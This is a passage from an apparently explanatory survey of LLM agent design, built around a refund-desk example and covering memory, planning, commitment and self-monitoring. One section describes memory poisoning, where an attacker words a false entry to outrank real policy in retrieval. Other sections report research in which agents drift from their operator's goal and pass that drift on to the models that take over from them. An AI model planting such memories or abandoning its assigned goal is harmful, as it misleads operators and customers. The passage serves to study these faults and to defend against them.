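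A person or an automated check still has to detect that the entry is false. *Selective Forgetting* (2026) observes that most work on agent memory concentrates on writing and reading entries rather than on principled removal. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports tests in which memory stores that only added entries did worse than no store at all once earlier facts had reversed. Revoking the contradicted entries kept the answers accurate.

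Automatic removal also causes errors. In an example from Yan and colleagues, a user adopted a dog named Buddy and later a second named Scout. An untrained memory manager treated the second adoption as contradicting the first, deleted Buddy and added Scout. Anyone who read the store afterwards would have found only a plausible entry about one dog. It is safer to mark an entry as revoked, with the date and reason, than to erase it, except where a customer has a right to have the data erased.

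Merging entries can distort them in a way that matters more for oversight. Suppose a customer writes that a manager once promised them refunds of up to $500 without approval. The agent stores the claim, and a later clean-up shortens it to "customer may receive refunds up to $500 without approval", which turns the claim into a permission. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* calls this "authority collapse" and reports that it occurred in 48 of 49 tested combinations of memory system and model. Storing an authority label with each memory eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions. In the refund store, a label such as "customer's claim, unconfirmed" would have to survive every rewrite, and a governor would have to refuse to treat anything with that label as policy.

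An attacker can exploit the same weakness. Retrieval by similarity favours entries that resemble the query, so anyone who can write to the store, perhaps just by sending messages that the agent saves, can word a false memory to resemble the requests they want it to influence. If the planted entry has a similarity of 0.9 to a future complaint and the real policy has 0.8, the planted entry ranks higher. Halving the planted entry's weight in the formula from *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* lowers its score to 0.45 and puts the policy back on top. But the agent needs a reason to distrust that particular entry, and it may have none without a record of the entry's source.

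A false memory can also lead an agent to store further misleading ones. Amanlou and colleagues cite evidence that retrieved experiences strongly influence an agent's later output and can pass on misleading precedents. Once the refund agent has paid one customer $500 because of the false permission, it may store that payment as an example of how to handle such requests. The next retrieval then returns two entries that support paying. Staff who find the original entry therefore need to know which summaries, merged entries, past cases and learned rules drew on it, because deleting only the original leaves the others in use.

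## Making plans and keeping to them

An agent that remembers the refund policy correctly still has to put its steps in the right order and keep to that order while staff take two days to answer. It may make a sound plan and then fail to follow it, or keep following a bad plan after the evidence no longer supports it.

### The refund as a planning problem

Planning researchers describe a task by its states, its actions and its goal. A state *s* is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Each action *a* has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it adds, add(*a*), and the facts it removes, del(*a*). Taking the action changes the state to

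*s*′ = (*s* − del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state containing every fact in the goal, where each action's preconditions are true immediately before that action.

Researchers usually write such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A domain file lists the types of object, the possible facts and the actions. A task file gives the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. The travel company would need one domain file for the refund desk and a short task file for each customer. In the running example, the initial state is that the request is open and the amount is above the limit, and the goal is that the refund is paid and the customer is informed.

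| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| check-identity | request open | identity confirmed | nothing |
| look-up-booking | identity confirmed | duplicate found | nothing |
| ask-for-approval | duplicate found, amount above limit | approval given | nothing |
| issue-refund | duplicate found, approval given | refund paid | approval given |
| write-to-customer | refund paid | customer informed | request open |

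The shortest plan performs the five actions in order from top to bottom, and no valid plan can skip any of them. Issue-refund removes the approval so that the agent can't use one approval to pay twice.

The table also contains two false assumptions, that looking up a booking always reveals a duplicate and that staff never refuse. Classical planning, the simplest kind, treats the effects of every action as certain. An agent that uses it has to compare each actual result with the expected one and plan again when they differ.

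### Four ways to get a plan

| Method | Source of knowledge about the actions | What is certain about the finished plan |
|---|---|---|
| A language model writes it | Training and the prompt | Nothing, until something checks it |
| A classical planner searches for it | A hand-written domain file | It is valid according to that file |
| A language model proposes and outside checkers reject | Training for the proposals, hand-written rules for the checks | It breaks none of the rules that the checkers cover |
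| A program searches over predicted outcomes | A world model learned from recorded experience | It scores well according to the predictions |

A classical planner starts from the initial state, works out which actions are possible, and explores the states they lead to. There are far too many states to visit, so the planner estimates how far each one is from the goal and tries the promising ones first. It often makes this estimate by solving an easier version of the problem in which actions never remove facts. The planner needs no training data, but somebody has to write the domain file.

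Language models need no domain file, but for years they planned badly. Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023), in *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, report that GPT-4, asked directly, solved 11% of small Tower of Hanoi puzzles, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. It solved 7% of a set of delivery problems and 0.2% of block-stacking problems in which the objects and actions had misleading names. In earlier tests on mazes of connected rooms, models gave routes that went in circles or used doors that didn't exist, even though they could usually tell that a door didn't exist when asked about it separately. Changing the names doesn't change the problem, so many researchers concluded that the models were recalling plans from their training text rather than working them out.

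### Frontier models against classical planners

That conclusion no longer fits the best models. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The tasks were much harder than those in the earlier studies. Block-stacking problems in PlanBench, a common benchmark, have at most 5 blocks, while the new ones had up to 477 and some needed plans of over 1,000 steps. The language models received the PDDL files and had no tools, and a separate program validated every plan they produced. Three classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. A second version of the test replaced all the names with random strings, which makes no difference to a classical planner.

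| System | Solved, ordinary names (of 360) | Solved, disguised names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks over the best planner is small enough to be due to chance, and results differed widely between domains. Gemini solved 44 of the 45 sandwich-making tasks, compared with 23 for Scorpion Maidu, but only 16 of the planetary rover tasks, compared with 31. Even so, a general-purpose model now plans about as well as programs built only for planning. Newer models have since come out, so the comparison probably understates what language models can do.

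Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 14 fewer tasks when the names were disguised. Its written reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the domains from their structure alone. For instance, it identified a puzzle full of random strings as Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes. It lost seven tasks in the domains it recognised and seven in the domains it never recognised. This counts against the idea that memory explains its score, although recognising a domain might have helped it remember a method.

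Names still matter for weaker models, and an agent can sometimes recover meaningful names from disguised ones. In one task in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026), o4-mini's success rate rose from 60% to 98% after it translated the disguised names back into meaningful ones. A company whose booking system calls a refund "TX_REV_7" should probably give that operation a clearer name before showing it to a model.

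Two things limit how far the comparison applies to a working agent. The planners usually solve a task within seconds on one processor core, while running DeepSeek-R1 alone takes over 1,000 GiB of specialised memory. The language models also received a complete and correct description of every action, whereas a refund agent gets a policy in English and a customer's account of what happened.

A language model can plan with less computation by writing one planning program for a whole domain. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025), such programs solved 563 tasks, compared with 557 for the planner LAMA. Contrary to the earlier studies, removing meaningful names from the PDDL sometimes improved the programs, and the reason is unclear.

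### Proposals and outside checkers

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University and one of the main skeptics of language models as planners, proposed a compromise with colleagues in 2024. In their LLM-Modulo framework, a language model suggests a plan and a set of critics checks it. Some critics test correctness, such as whether each action's preconditions hold or whether the plan fits the budget. Others assess style or preference. A controller collects the objections and returns them to the model, which tries again until no objections remain or time runs out. If the correctness critics are sound, the system won't accept a plan that breaks their rules, even if the model often suggests bad ones. The language model can also help draft the domain file, which people then correct.

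Repetition accounts for much of the method's power. If each proposal has an independent chance *p* of being valid, the chance of at least one valid plan in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If attempts were independent, a model that is right 30% of the time would succeed at least once in five attempts 83% of the time. In practice they aren't, because a model that fails a task once will often fail it again.

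Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026) show both effects in *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, 102 block-stacking problems with 180 seconds for each. In one condition, the model wrote a whole plan and a validator accepted or rejected it. After a rejection, the model started again without being told what was wrong. It solved 63.7% of the problems this way, typically within two attempts, and typically made fifteen attempts at the problems it failed to solve. A classical planner solved 85.3%.

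In another condition, the model took one action at a time in a simulator, saw the resulting state and could restart at any time. This raised the score only to 66.7% and used 5.7 times as many tokens per solved problem. Each problem was run once per condition, so the three-point difference could easily be noise. The model gave up on six problems that it judged impossible, four of which it had solved in the other condition. Göbel and colleagues suggest that the simulator helped so little because it showed what had happened but not whether the agent was getting closer to the goal. A programmer's tests do show that, which may be why coding agents gain so much more from feedback.

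On the refund desk, a critic would catch any plan that puts payment before the request for approval. It needs only the table of actions and a few lines of code. It may rarely reject a capable model's plans, but it takes almost no compute to run.

### Searching over predicted outcomes

Writing down every action and its effects is impractical for a robot hand closing on a cup. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed that machines should learn a world model instead, a network *f* that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The agent plans by trying out sequences of actions on the model and choosing the one with the lowest total cost:

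minimise *C*(*s*₁) + *C*(*s*₂) + … + *C*(*s*ₙ), where *s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

The cost *C* measures how far a predicted state is from what the designers want, and can include terms for safety limits. LeCun's design predicts an abstract summary of the next state rather than every pixel, since most pixels don't matter to the plan.

Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, was a substantial step towards this. Meta trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. Given a picture of the desired result, the model could then plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects, even in laboratories that were absent from the training data. LeCun has since left Meta to found a company that develops world models.

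These successes involve short physical movements, and errors build up as plans get longer. If each prediction is right 95% of the time, all ten predictions in a chain will be right about 60% of the time. A refund desk would also need to predict how staff and customers respond, and a company's records of past cases provide little evidence for that. The desk already has a hand-written table with five rows, which is cheaper and easier to inspect. Learned world models are better suited to tasks where people can't write such a table.

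### A planner modelled on the brain

Mondal, Webb and Momennejad noticed that GPT-4 could often do the separate parts of planning but failed to combine them. Their Modular Agentic Planner gives each part to its own language-model call, with a division of labour based on the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in planning. The journal version, *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*, appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2025. There are six modules:

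- The task decomposer sets an intermediate goal.
- The actor proposes two possible actions.
- The monitor checks them against the rules and returns invalid ones to the actor with an explanation.
- The predictor works out the state that each action would produce.
- The evaluator estimates how many steps would remain from there.
- The orchestrator decides whether the agent has reached the current goal.

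The planner looks two moves ahead, picks the action that leads to the best predicted state, and repeats. It combines a checker with a search over predicted outcomes, but the checker and the world model that predicts those outcomes are both prompts to GPT-4.

The baselines included GPT-4 with worked examples, GPT-4 with written-out reasoning, a debate between several copies of the model, and tree-of-thought, an earlier method that searches through alternative lines of reasoning. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, using average rather than best-run scores.

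| Task | GPT-4 asked directly | Best baseline | Modular Agentic Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route to the larger reward | 54 | 91 | 100 |
| Four-step route between two rooms | 20 | 50 | 95 |
| Route after a door closes | 54 | 69 | 85 |
| Route after the rewards change | 31 | 54 | 48 |
| Tower of Hanoi, three disks | 11 | 46 | 74 |
| Tower of Hanoi, four disks | 2 | 5 | 24 |
| Deliveries by truck and plane | 7 | 17 | 24 |
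| Block-stacking with misleading names | 0.2 | 10.6 | 27.4 |

On StrategyQA, which asks questions such as whether Aristotle owned a laptop, the planner scored 87.7% and written-out reasoning 84.7%.

Removing the task decomposer alone lowered the score on the three-disk puzzle from 74% to 50%. Removing only the search lowered it to 32%, and removing only the monitor lowered it to 27%, with 31% of moves breaking the rules. The monitor therefore contributed the most, but it was also the easiest module to replace, since a few lines of ordinary code can check the two rules of the Tower of Hanoi. Mondal and colleagues didn't compare their planner with GPT-4 plus such a program and repeated attempts, which would have been the simplest serious alternative.

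The planner made about 149 model calls and processed 109,000 input tokens per three-disk puzzle, compared with one call and 811 tokens for GPT-4 with worked examples. A version that reused earlier answers cut this to 42 calls and 47,000 tokens without losing accuracy. The extra calls alone don't explain the scores, because tree-of-thought made about 46 calls and solved 6%. The planner also depended heavily on the worked examples in its modules' prompts. Without them, it solved 8.2% of the block-stacking problems with misleading names, barely more than the 7.8% that GPT-4 solved with examples and no modules.

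These experiments used GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B. Models such as GPT-5 now solve far larger problems in a single call, apparently because they learned in training to coordinate the steps that GPT-4 needed the modules to coordinate. Sutton's argument about hand-built structure would lead us to expect this. The designers drew a useful list of parts from the prefrontal cortex, but we can't tell from the scores whether a planner with different parts would have done worse.

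### Rules for dropping an intention

Suppose the refund agent has made its five-step plan and asked staff for approval. During the two days it waits, its only task on this case is to remember what it intends to do. Belief-desire-intention agents treat this as a problem of commitment. In the 1980s the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that people form intentions partly to avoid deciding everything afresh at every moment. An intention settles a question until there is a reason to reopen it, and rules out conflicting options in the meantime. Fan and Lan write that commitment in software is meant to prevent both goal drift and endless replanning.

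The agent then needs a rule for letting go. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, who formalised these agents in 1991, distinguished three:

- Under blind commitment, the agent keeps an intention until it believes it has achieved it.
- Under single-minded commitment, it also drops the intention once it believes that success is impossible.
- Under open-minded commitment, it keeps the intention only while it still has the goal behind it.

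If staff refuse the refund, a blindly committed agent keeps asking, while a single-minded agent stops. If the customer instead withdraws the complaint while the request is pending, the single-minded agent pays anyway because paying is still possible, but an open-minded agent drops the case.

The wording of the intention matters as much as the rule. If the intention is "issue a refund" and the hotel has already returned the money, the agent has neither achieved its intention nor found it impossible, so under either of the first two rules it pays the customer a second time. If the intention is "the customer has the $240 back", the hotel's credit satisfies it, and the agent drops it under all three rules as long as it learns of the credit.

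Checking too often can also make an agent perform worse. David Kinny and Georgeff ran simulations in which "bold" agents finished each plan before reconsidering it and "cautious" ones reconsidered at every step. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and cautious ones when it changed fast. A refund agent could reconsider only when something relevant happens, such as a new message or a change to the booking. Because these rules are explicit code, a verification tool can examine them in advance, which isn't possible for a commitment that exists only as a sentence in a prompt.

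### Goal drift

Most language-model agents have no such rule. *Technical Report* (2025) measured goal drift in several models, defining it as a tendency to deviate from a neutral baseline under competing goals, or after pursuing another goal as a means to an end. All the agents it tested drifted more when the task was long and other parties pressed them to change course, seemingly in part because they increasingly copied patterns from their own earlier behaviour as the context filled up.

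Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. An agent manages a fund with instructions to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders urge it to cut emissions. Its drift at step *t* is

GD = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in profit stocks − money in emissions stocks) / total budget

If the agent puts $80 of every $100 into profit stocks and $20 into the others, its drift is 0.2. Uninvested cash counts at half weight, so an agent with $60 in profit stocks and $40 in cash also has a drift of 0.2.

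Under this pressure, GPT-4o-mini drifted, while all the newer models showed little or no drift over 30 steps. Menon and colleagues then had each newer model take over from a GPT-4o-mini run that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. A model's readiness to obey its operator over a user didn't predict the result, since Qwen3-235B did fairly well on a direct test of this and still drifted.

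Some of this drift may reflect poor execution rather than a lost goal. In a related experiment, in which agents had to switch goals partway through, several models invested new money correctly but didn't sell the shares they already held. Explicitly telling the agents to use the whole budget, including existing shares, removed most of GPT-5-mini's drift after a takeover. The fund was simulated, with ten runs per condition. A second simulation, of an emergency room, suggested that inherited drift depends heavily on the setting.

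The takeover result still matters for ordinary agents, because many harnesses give routine work to a cheap model and call a stronger one when a case becomes difficult. If the cheap model has spent twenty messages steering the customer towards a voucher, the stronger one reads all twenty before it acts. Passing on the stored intention and the confirmed facts without most of the conversation might avoid this, though Menon and colleagues didn't test it.

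### Settling too early

Agents can also commit too firmly to a plan or an interpretation. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) defines premature commitment as settling early in a way that rules out useful revision. For example, an agent might read the Lisbon complaint as a double charge, search only for evidence of one, and never consider that the customer may have cancelled.

To look for a warning sign inside the model, researchers ran Llama 3.1 70B ten times on each of 100 questions and compared the network's internal activity across runs at the fourth step. When the activity was more similar, the runs tended to vary less in length (a correlation of −0.35). But much of this arose because the runs had retrieved the same documents, and the link disappeared on hard questions. Activity was also as similar on questions the agent consistently got wrong as on those it got right,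 so the signal indicates that an agent has settled on a course, but not whether that course is correct. Instructing the agent to commit to a strategy made its behaviour 28% less variable than a neutral instruction of the same length did, but didn't improve accuracy.

*DeepRewind* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) is designed to prevent the fault in agents that research questions on the web. The system keeps a graph of how sources, claims and conclusions depend on one another. Before the agent accepts a conclusion, a language model predicts how strongly it would narrow the alternatives, how much contrary information it would suppress and how hard it would be to undo. The system averages these predictions into an irreversibility score, then multiplies the score by the chance that later research will not expose a mistake. If the product is too high, the system can block the conclusion.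 With a threshold of 0.35, a conclusion scoring 0.6 would pass if later research had a 50% chance of exposing a mistake (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30), but not if the chance were 20% (0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48).

If new evidence overturns an accepted conclusion, the system withdraws it and marks everything that depended on it as stale, while keeping findings with independent support. Soar does something similar when a fact behind a substate changes.

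With GPT-4o as the agent, later evidence invalidated 31.7% of accepted conclusions without the system and 13.1% with it. When the agent began from the least plausible of five hypotheses, the figures were 46.4% and 20.2%. The share of reference findings that the agent recovered rose by 3.6 percentage points on average across four models, and runs took 14% longer. The main measure counts only mistakes that the agent's own later research uncovered, so an agent that stopped researching would score perfectly. Abaskohi and colleagues found that using the predictions about reversibility helped, but they couldn't check whether those predictions were accurate.

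Goal drift is a fault in how an agent holds its goal, while premature commitment is usually a fault in how it holds a belief or a method. They are not opposite ends of one scale, as an instruction to "stay on course" implies. The refund agent should keep the goal of settling the complaint correctly until a stated condition for dropping it is met, but should give up the belief that there was a double charge as soon as the records contradict it. A design that stores goals and beliefs separately can apply a different rule to each.

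### How GraSP repairs a plan

*GraSP* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the system that closed one of Fan and Lan's proposed gaps, concentrates on the method. It starts from a library of skills, each with preconditions and expected effects. For a new task, it retrieves about five skills based on both their relevance to the task and their record in similar past cases. It then either plans or runs an ordinary ReAct loop, depending on its confidence in the selection. That confidence is based on signs such as how clearly the best skill beats the second and how much of the goal the skills cover.

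When GraSP plans, a language model proposes the steps and the system links them in a graph. A link shows that one step makes another's precondition true, supplies data the other needs, or should preferably come before it. The system may later change an order that is only preferred. At each step, GraSP checks the preconditions, runs the skill, then checks that the expected effect occurred. If a check fails, GraSP tries one of five repairs.

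| Repair | What changes | On the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Rebind | The step's inputs | The agent used the wrong booking number |
| Insert a prerequisite | New steps before the failed one | Nobody has asked for approval yet |
| Substitute | The skill, with the same result | The card has expired, so the agent pays by bank transfer |
| Rewire | Links between nearby steps | The payment record is offline, so the agent checks the booking first |
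| Bypass | The step disappears | The hotel has already refunded the customer |

Each repair may alter only a small neighbourhood of the graph, typically four or five steps regardless of the plan's length, and must leave earlier verified steps unchanged. If repairs fail, GraSP makes a new plan for what remains. If that fails too, it falls back on ReAct.

ReAct scored 66.4 on simulated household tasks with DeepSeek V3.2. Giving it the retrieved skills as a plain list raised the score to 74.9, and the full GraSP system reached 80.6, so the skills produced more of the gain than the graph and the repairs did. Replacing local repair with a completely new plan after each failure lowered GraSP's score to 77.4. GraSP outscored the other methods with all eight models tested, but 13–18% of episodes still failed after every fallback. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026)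 points out that the comparison between repairing and replanning equalised attempts, not tokens or actions, so it doesn't establish that repair uses fewer of either.

ReAct, the last fallback, has no preconditions, so a refund agent that reaches it after several failures would be handling its most difficult cases with the fewest checks. This is another reason to enforce the approval rule on the refund tool itself.

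### What a checker can and cannot catch

A checker is most useful when its rules cover everything that makes a plan acceptable and each test runs quickly. Block-stacking meets both conditions, and so does much of programming when the tests are good. The language model can then propose plans freely, because a wrong one wastes only time.

Retrying becomes dangerous when the checker's rules have gaps. Suppose a checker accepts every correct plan but also 5% of the faulty ones, and the agent keeps proposing plans until one passes. If 30% of its proposals are correct, about 10% of the accepted plans will be faulty. On a hard task where only 2% are correct, that rises to 71%, because the agent submits many more faulty plans before one passes. Limiting the number of attempts and then referring the case to a person guards against this better than allowing more attempts.

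More attempts don't help if the description of the task is wrong. If the refund desk's domain file misdescribes one case in ten, even perfect planning succeeds in at most nine out of ten. If the file omits an action, such as paying in vouchers, the checker rejects good plans that use it, even when the customer has asked for vouchers. The checker also accepts bad plans if a precondition is missing. Without the approval condition, a classical planner would choose the faulty four-step plan because it is shorter.

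The facts in the initial state can be wrong too. The look-up returns two identical entries for $240, which count as a duplicate in the table of actions, but the customer may have booked two rooms. If so, every precondition holds, every step has its expected effect, and the company refunds a room that was used. To prevent this, the agent would have to ask the hotel how many rooms were occupied, and it will do so only if the plan includes that question or the agent has a reason to doubt its first reading.

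## Making the agent monitor its own reasoning

Researchers call an agent's capacity to doubt its own conclusions, and to act on the doubt, metacognition or self-monitoring. The word covers three abilities that an agent can have separately:

- The agent can estimate its chance of being right, for example by putting the chance of a double charge at 70%.
- It can notice an error, for example when the hotel replies that guests slept in both rooms.
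- It can change its method because of the error, by no longer accepting identical entries as proof and asking the hotel before it pays.

An agent might correctly estimate 70% and still pay without checking, or notice the contradiction and still search the same booking records again. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) call both estimating and noticing "monitoring", and they call changing the method "control". They point out that many papers use "metacognition" loosely, for any system that reflects on its output and revises it.

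### MIDCA's second cycle

Some architectures supply these abilities through separate modules placed on top of ordinary reasoning, a design that Laird, Lebiere and colleagues (2025) call hierarchical. A clear example is MIDCA, the metacognitive integrated dual-cycle architecture. Its lower cycle perceives the world, interprets it, evaluates progress, commits to a goal, plans and acts. Its upper cycle has the same six phases, but it takes a trace of the lower cycle as its input and acts by changing how the lower cycle works. Soar instead relies on impasses, which use the same cycle as everything else.

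Cox, Mohammad and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Metacognition*, describe the first complete version. The trace alternates between mental actions, such as planning, and mental states. Each state records the current goal, the list of goals, the plan, the agent's picture of the world, any surprises, the explanations found for them and the last action. The upper cycle compares the trace with expectations that have three parts:

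(state before, mental action, state after)

One expectation is that an agent that starts planning with a goal will finish with a plan. If planning ends without one, the reasoning has failed, even if nothing has gone wrong in the world. The upper cycle then searches a library of explanation patterns for one that fits the failure and sets a goal for itself. The goal may be to switch to another planning method, to change what the agent is trying to achieve, or to learn something.

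In the test, a simulated gardener had to spray invasive plants and preserve native ones, but its description of spraying left out the fact that herbicide also kills plants in neighbouring squares. When a native plant died, the lower cycle detected the surprise but found no explanation, which violated the expectation that a surprise leads to an explanation. The upper cycle matched this failure to a pattern: the agent had just sprayed and nobody else was nearby, so its knowledge of spraying must be incomplete. It then set a goal to learn about spraying, ran a learning algorithm on the failed cases and added the missing effect to the description. If another gardener had been spraying nearby, the lower cycle could have attributed the death to that gardener, and the upper cycle would have had no failure to diagnose.

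The learning gardener achieved more of its goals than an ordinary planner in two experiments of 2,000 trials each. But the ordinary planner could neither monitor itself nor learn, so the experiments don't separate the benefits of monitoring from those of learning. A simple program that revised its description of spraying after every unexpected death might have done as well. Cox and colleagues consider a comparison with a learner that lacks metacognition problematic, because they regard deliberate, goal-driven learning as metacognitive. That definition is defensible, but a developer still needs the comparison to decide whether the second cycle is worth building.

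On the refund desk, the same design would start working after the hotel complained that the company had refunded a room the guests had used. The agent would find no explanation in its rules, and the upper cycle might conclude that its knowledge of duplicate bookings was incomplete. That would prevent the next mistaken payment but not this one. Cox and colleagues call this hindsight. They also describe a form of foresight, in which the agent predicts that it will fail at a goal and hands the goal to another agent before planning. Controlling reasoning while it is still running remains future work.

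According to *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (2025), a systematic review, MIDCA's upper cycle reads only the part of the trace that covers the latest phase, and it doesn't run in parallel with the lower cycle. Reading so little keeps each check short, but the upper cycle could miss an error when the evidence is spread over a long run, for example when part of it is a customer's mention of "our rooms" twenty messages earlier. MIDCA also runs a whole upper cycle after every phase of the lower one, so if each phase in both cycles were a call to a language model, six ordinary calls could lead to as many as 36 more. Cox and colleagues accept that an agent short of time may do better to spend it on the task.

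### Certainty in CLARION

CLARION, a cognitive architecture that combines readable rules with neural networks, has a metacognitive subsystem with much wider powers. *Modeling Meta-Cognition in a Cognitive Architecture* (Sun, Zhang and Mathews, 2005) lists seven kinds of control. The subsystem can set goals and rewards, filter what the other subsystems receive, choose how they learn, choose how they reason, select among their outputs, shift the balance between rules and networks, and adjust numerical settings such as learning rates. It can also interrupt a running process.

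The information for these decisions comes from a monitoring buffer, which records how strongly the agent's reasoning supports each conclusion compared with its rivals. If conclusion *i* has strength *S*ᵢ, its relative strength is

*RS*ᵢ = *S*ᵢ / (*S*₁ + *S*₂ + …)

Suppose the refund agent gives "double charge" a strength of 0.6 and "two rooms" a strength of 0.5. Their relative strengths are 55% and 45%, so the buffer shows that they are close. If the agent had not generated "two rooms", "double charge" would have a relative strength of 100% on the same evidence.

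People seem to make a similar mistake. In a 1986 experiment by the psychologist Janet Metcalfe, students worked on a puzzle and rated every ten seconds, from 0 to 10, how close they felt to the solution. Just before answering, those who got it right gave lower ratings than those who got it wrong. Metcalfe proposed that the successful students were weighing several plausible answers, while the others had thought of only one. Sun and colleagues reproduced the pattern in CLARION, with average final ratings of 3.3 for correct answers and 5.2 for wrong ones. They did this by giving the more confident simulated students fewer rules that suggested possible answers. The simulation therefore shows that this mechanism can produce the pattern, but not that the students actually reasoned this way. It also tested the monitoring buffer much more than the ability to change method, because the subsystem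 chose a way of reasoning at the start and did not need to replace it.

This weakness applies to any agent that measures certainty by comparing the options it is considering. A developer can reduce it by making the agent produce at least one rival explanation before anything uses its confidence estimate.

### Choosing between a fast and a slow solver

Another family of designs limits self-monitoring to deciding whether a quick answer is good enough. *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (2021) proposed SOFAI, for "slow and fast AI", based on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's account of intuitive and deliberate thought. Fast solvers answer from experience, slow ones reason and search, and a metacognitive agent decides whether to call a slow one. In the navigation version described in *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation* (2022), this decision depends on the resources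 available, the amount the slow solver is likely to use, the expected reward from each solver and the fast solver's confidence.

*Fast and Slow Planning* (Fabiano, Horesh and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to planning problems. One fast solver finds the most similar past problem and reuses its plan. Another is a language model fine-tuned on planning problems, which produces a valid plan about 90% of the time and derives a confidence score from the probabilities of its tokens. The metacognitive module accepts a fast plan if the confidence is high enough. Otherwise, it estimates how much better the slow planner's answer would be, and calls that planner only if the improvement justifies the extra time. Fabiano and colleagues report that the combination solved more problems than the slow planner alone and took less time on average.

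The module's settings need as much attention as its design. By default, the module accepts a plan that achieves half of the goals. The refund task has two goals, paying the refund and informing the customer, so a plan that only informed the customer would pass.

*Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) extended the design to pairs of language models. In the main experiments, the fast solver was Granite 3.3 8B with reasoning switched off, and the slow one was DeepSeek R1 8B, a reasoning model. The metacognitive module checks each answer from the fast model, returns a list of faults and lets it try again, up to 15 times. If the attempts run out or stop improving, the module calls the slow model. One task was to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour, and the others were to repair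 faulty programs.

| Task | Slow model alone | Fast model, module and slow model |
|---|---|---|
| Colouring networks of 25 points | 2% | 42% |
| Repairing Python programs | 37% | 70% |
| Repairing C++ programs | 40% | 73% |

These gains are large, but the module relied on checking programs, rather than reflection, to find the errors. A short program counted the links that broke the colouring rule, and an online service ran each repaired program against hidden tests, then returned a failing example with the correct output. The slow model on its own had neither this feedback nor the extra attempts, so a fairer test would give it the same checker and the same number of tries. The results support using a good checker to oversee a small model, but they provide little evidence on whether the model can judge itself.

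Khandelwal and colleagues also varied what the slow model received when it took over. Seeing the fast model's failed attempts helped the slow model repair programs but made it worse at colouring networks. They suggest that a faulty program needs only a local change, while a bad colouring may need a fresh start. Menon and colleagues found that goal drift can be inherited, which is another reason not to pass on the whole history by default.

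### Why a critic needs authority

Suppose a second model call reviews the refund agent's work and concludes that nobody has established a double charge. If that conclusion goes into a log, staff may not read it until after the payment. If the harness adds it to the prompt, the agent may or may not take it into account. A gate can block the refund, but the agent can then look up the bookings again, find the same two entries and submit the same request. The review changes the agent's reasoning only if it can also remove booking records from the list of acceptable evidence and start a different procedure, such as asking the hotel.

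A log or a critic without that authority is therefore not self-monitoring as Fan and Lan define it, and none of the modern systems they reviewed gave that authority to a diagnosis made during a run. The paired-model version of SOFAI, which they did not review, does switch solvers mid-task. But it switches because attempts have failed or stalled, without working out why, so it would respond the same way to a hard problem, a badly worded one and a broken checker.

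A log or a critic without this authority can still be useful. Staff can use the log to improve the agent's next version, and a critic that gates actions is often the right protection against harmful ones. But if the agent has chosen the wrong method, neither helps it find a better one.

### How well language models judge their own work

Language models can often predict their own success better than chance, but they make poor use of the prediction. In one study that Liu and colleagues review, leading models didn't predict their success any better as they became more familiar with a task, and reasoning models predicted no better than others. Another study found models overconfident on several kinds of task and poor at adjusting their confidence based on past performance. In debates, opposing models each claimed a high chance of having won, which couldn't be true of both. But some commercial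 models judged their own answers more accurately than people did when forecasting American football games, although experiments of this kind tend to use fewer than 50 examples.

Part of the problem is the scale researchers use. When models rated their confidence from 0 to 100, more than three quarters of the ratings fell on three values. A scale from 0 to 20 gave more informative ratings. If a refund agent reports 95% confidence on nearly every case, its supervisor can't use the number to decide which cases to check.

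The weakest part of self-monitoring is acting on the estimate of success. Liu and colleagues report that models often fail to adapt even when their internal activity contains information about whether they will succeed. In one experiment, a probe, a small classifier trained on that activity, improved decisions about when to use a tool. The information was available, but using it took an external component. A developer running an open-weight model could add a similar probe and have a governor act on its output. Models are also poor at deciding whether to keep searching or move on, which long tasks constantly require.

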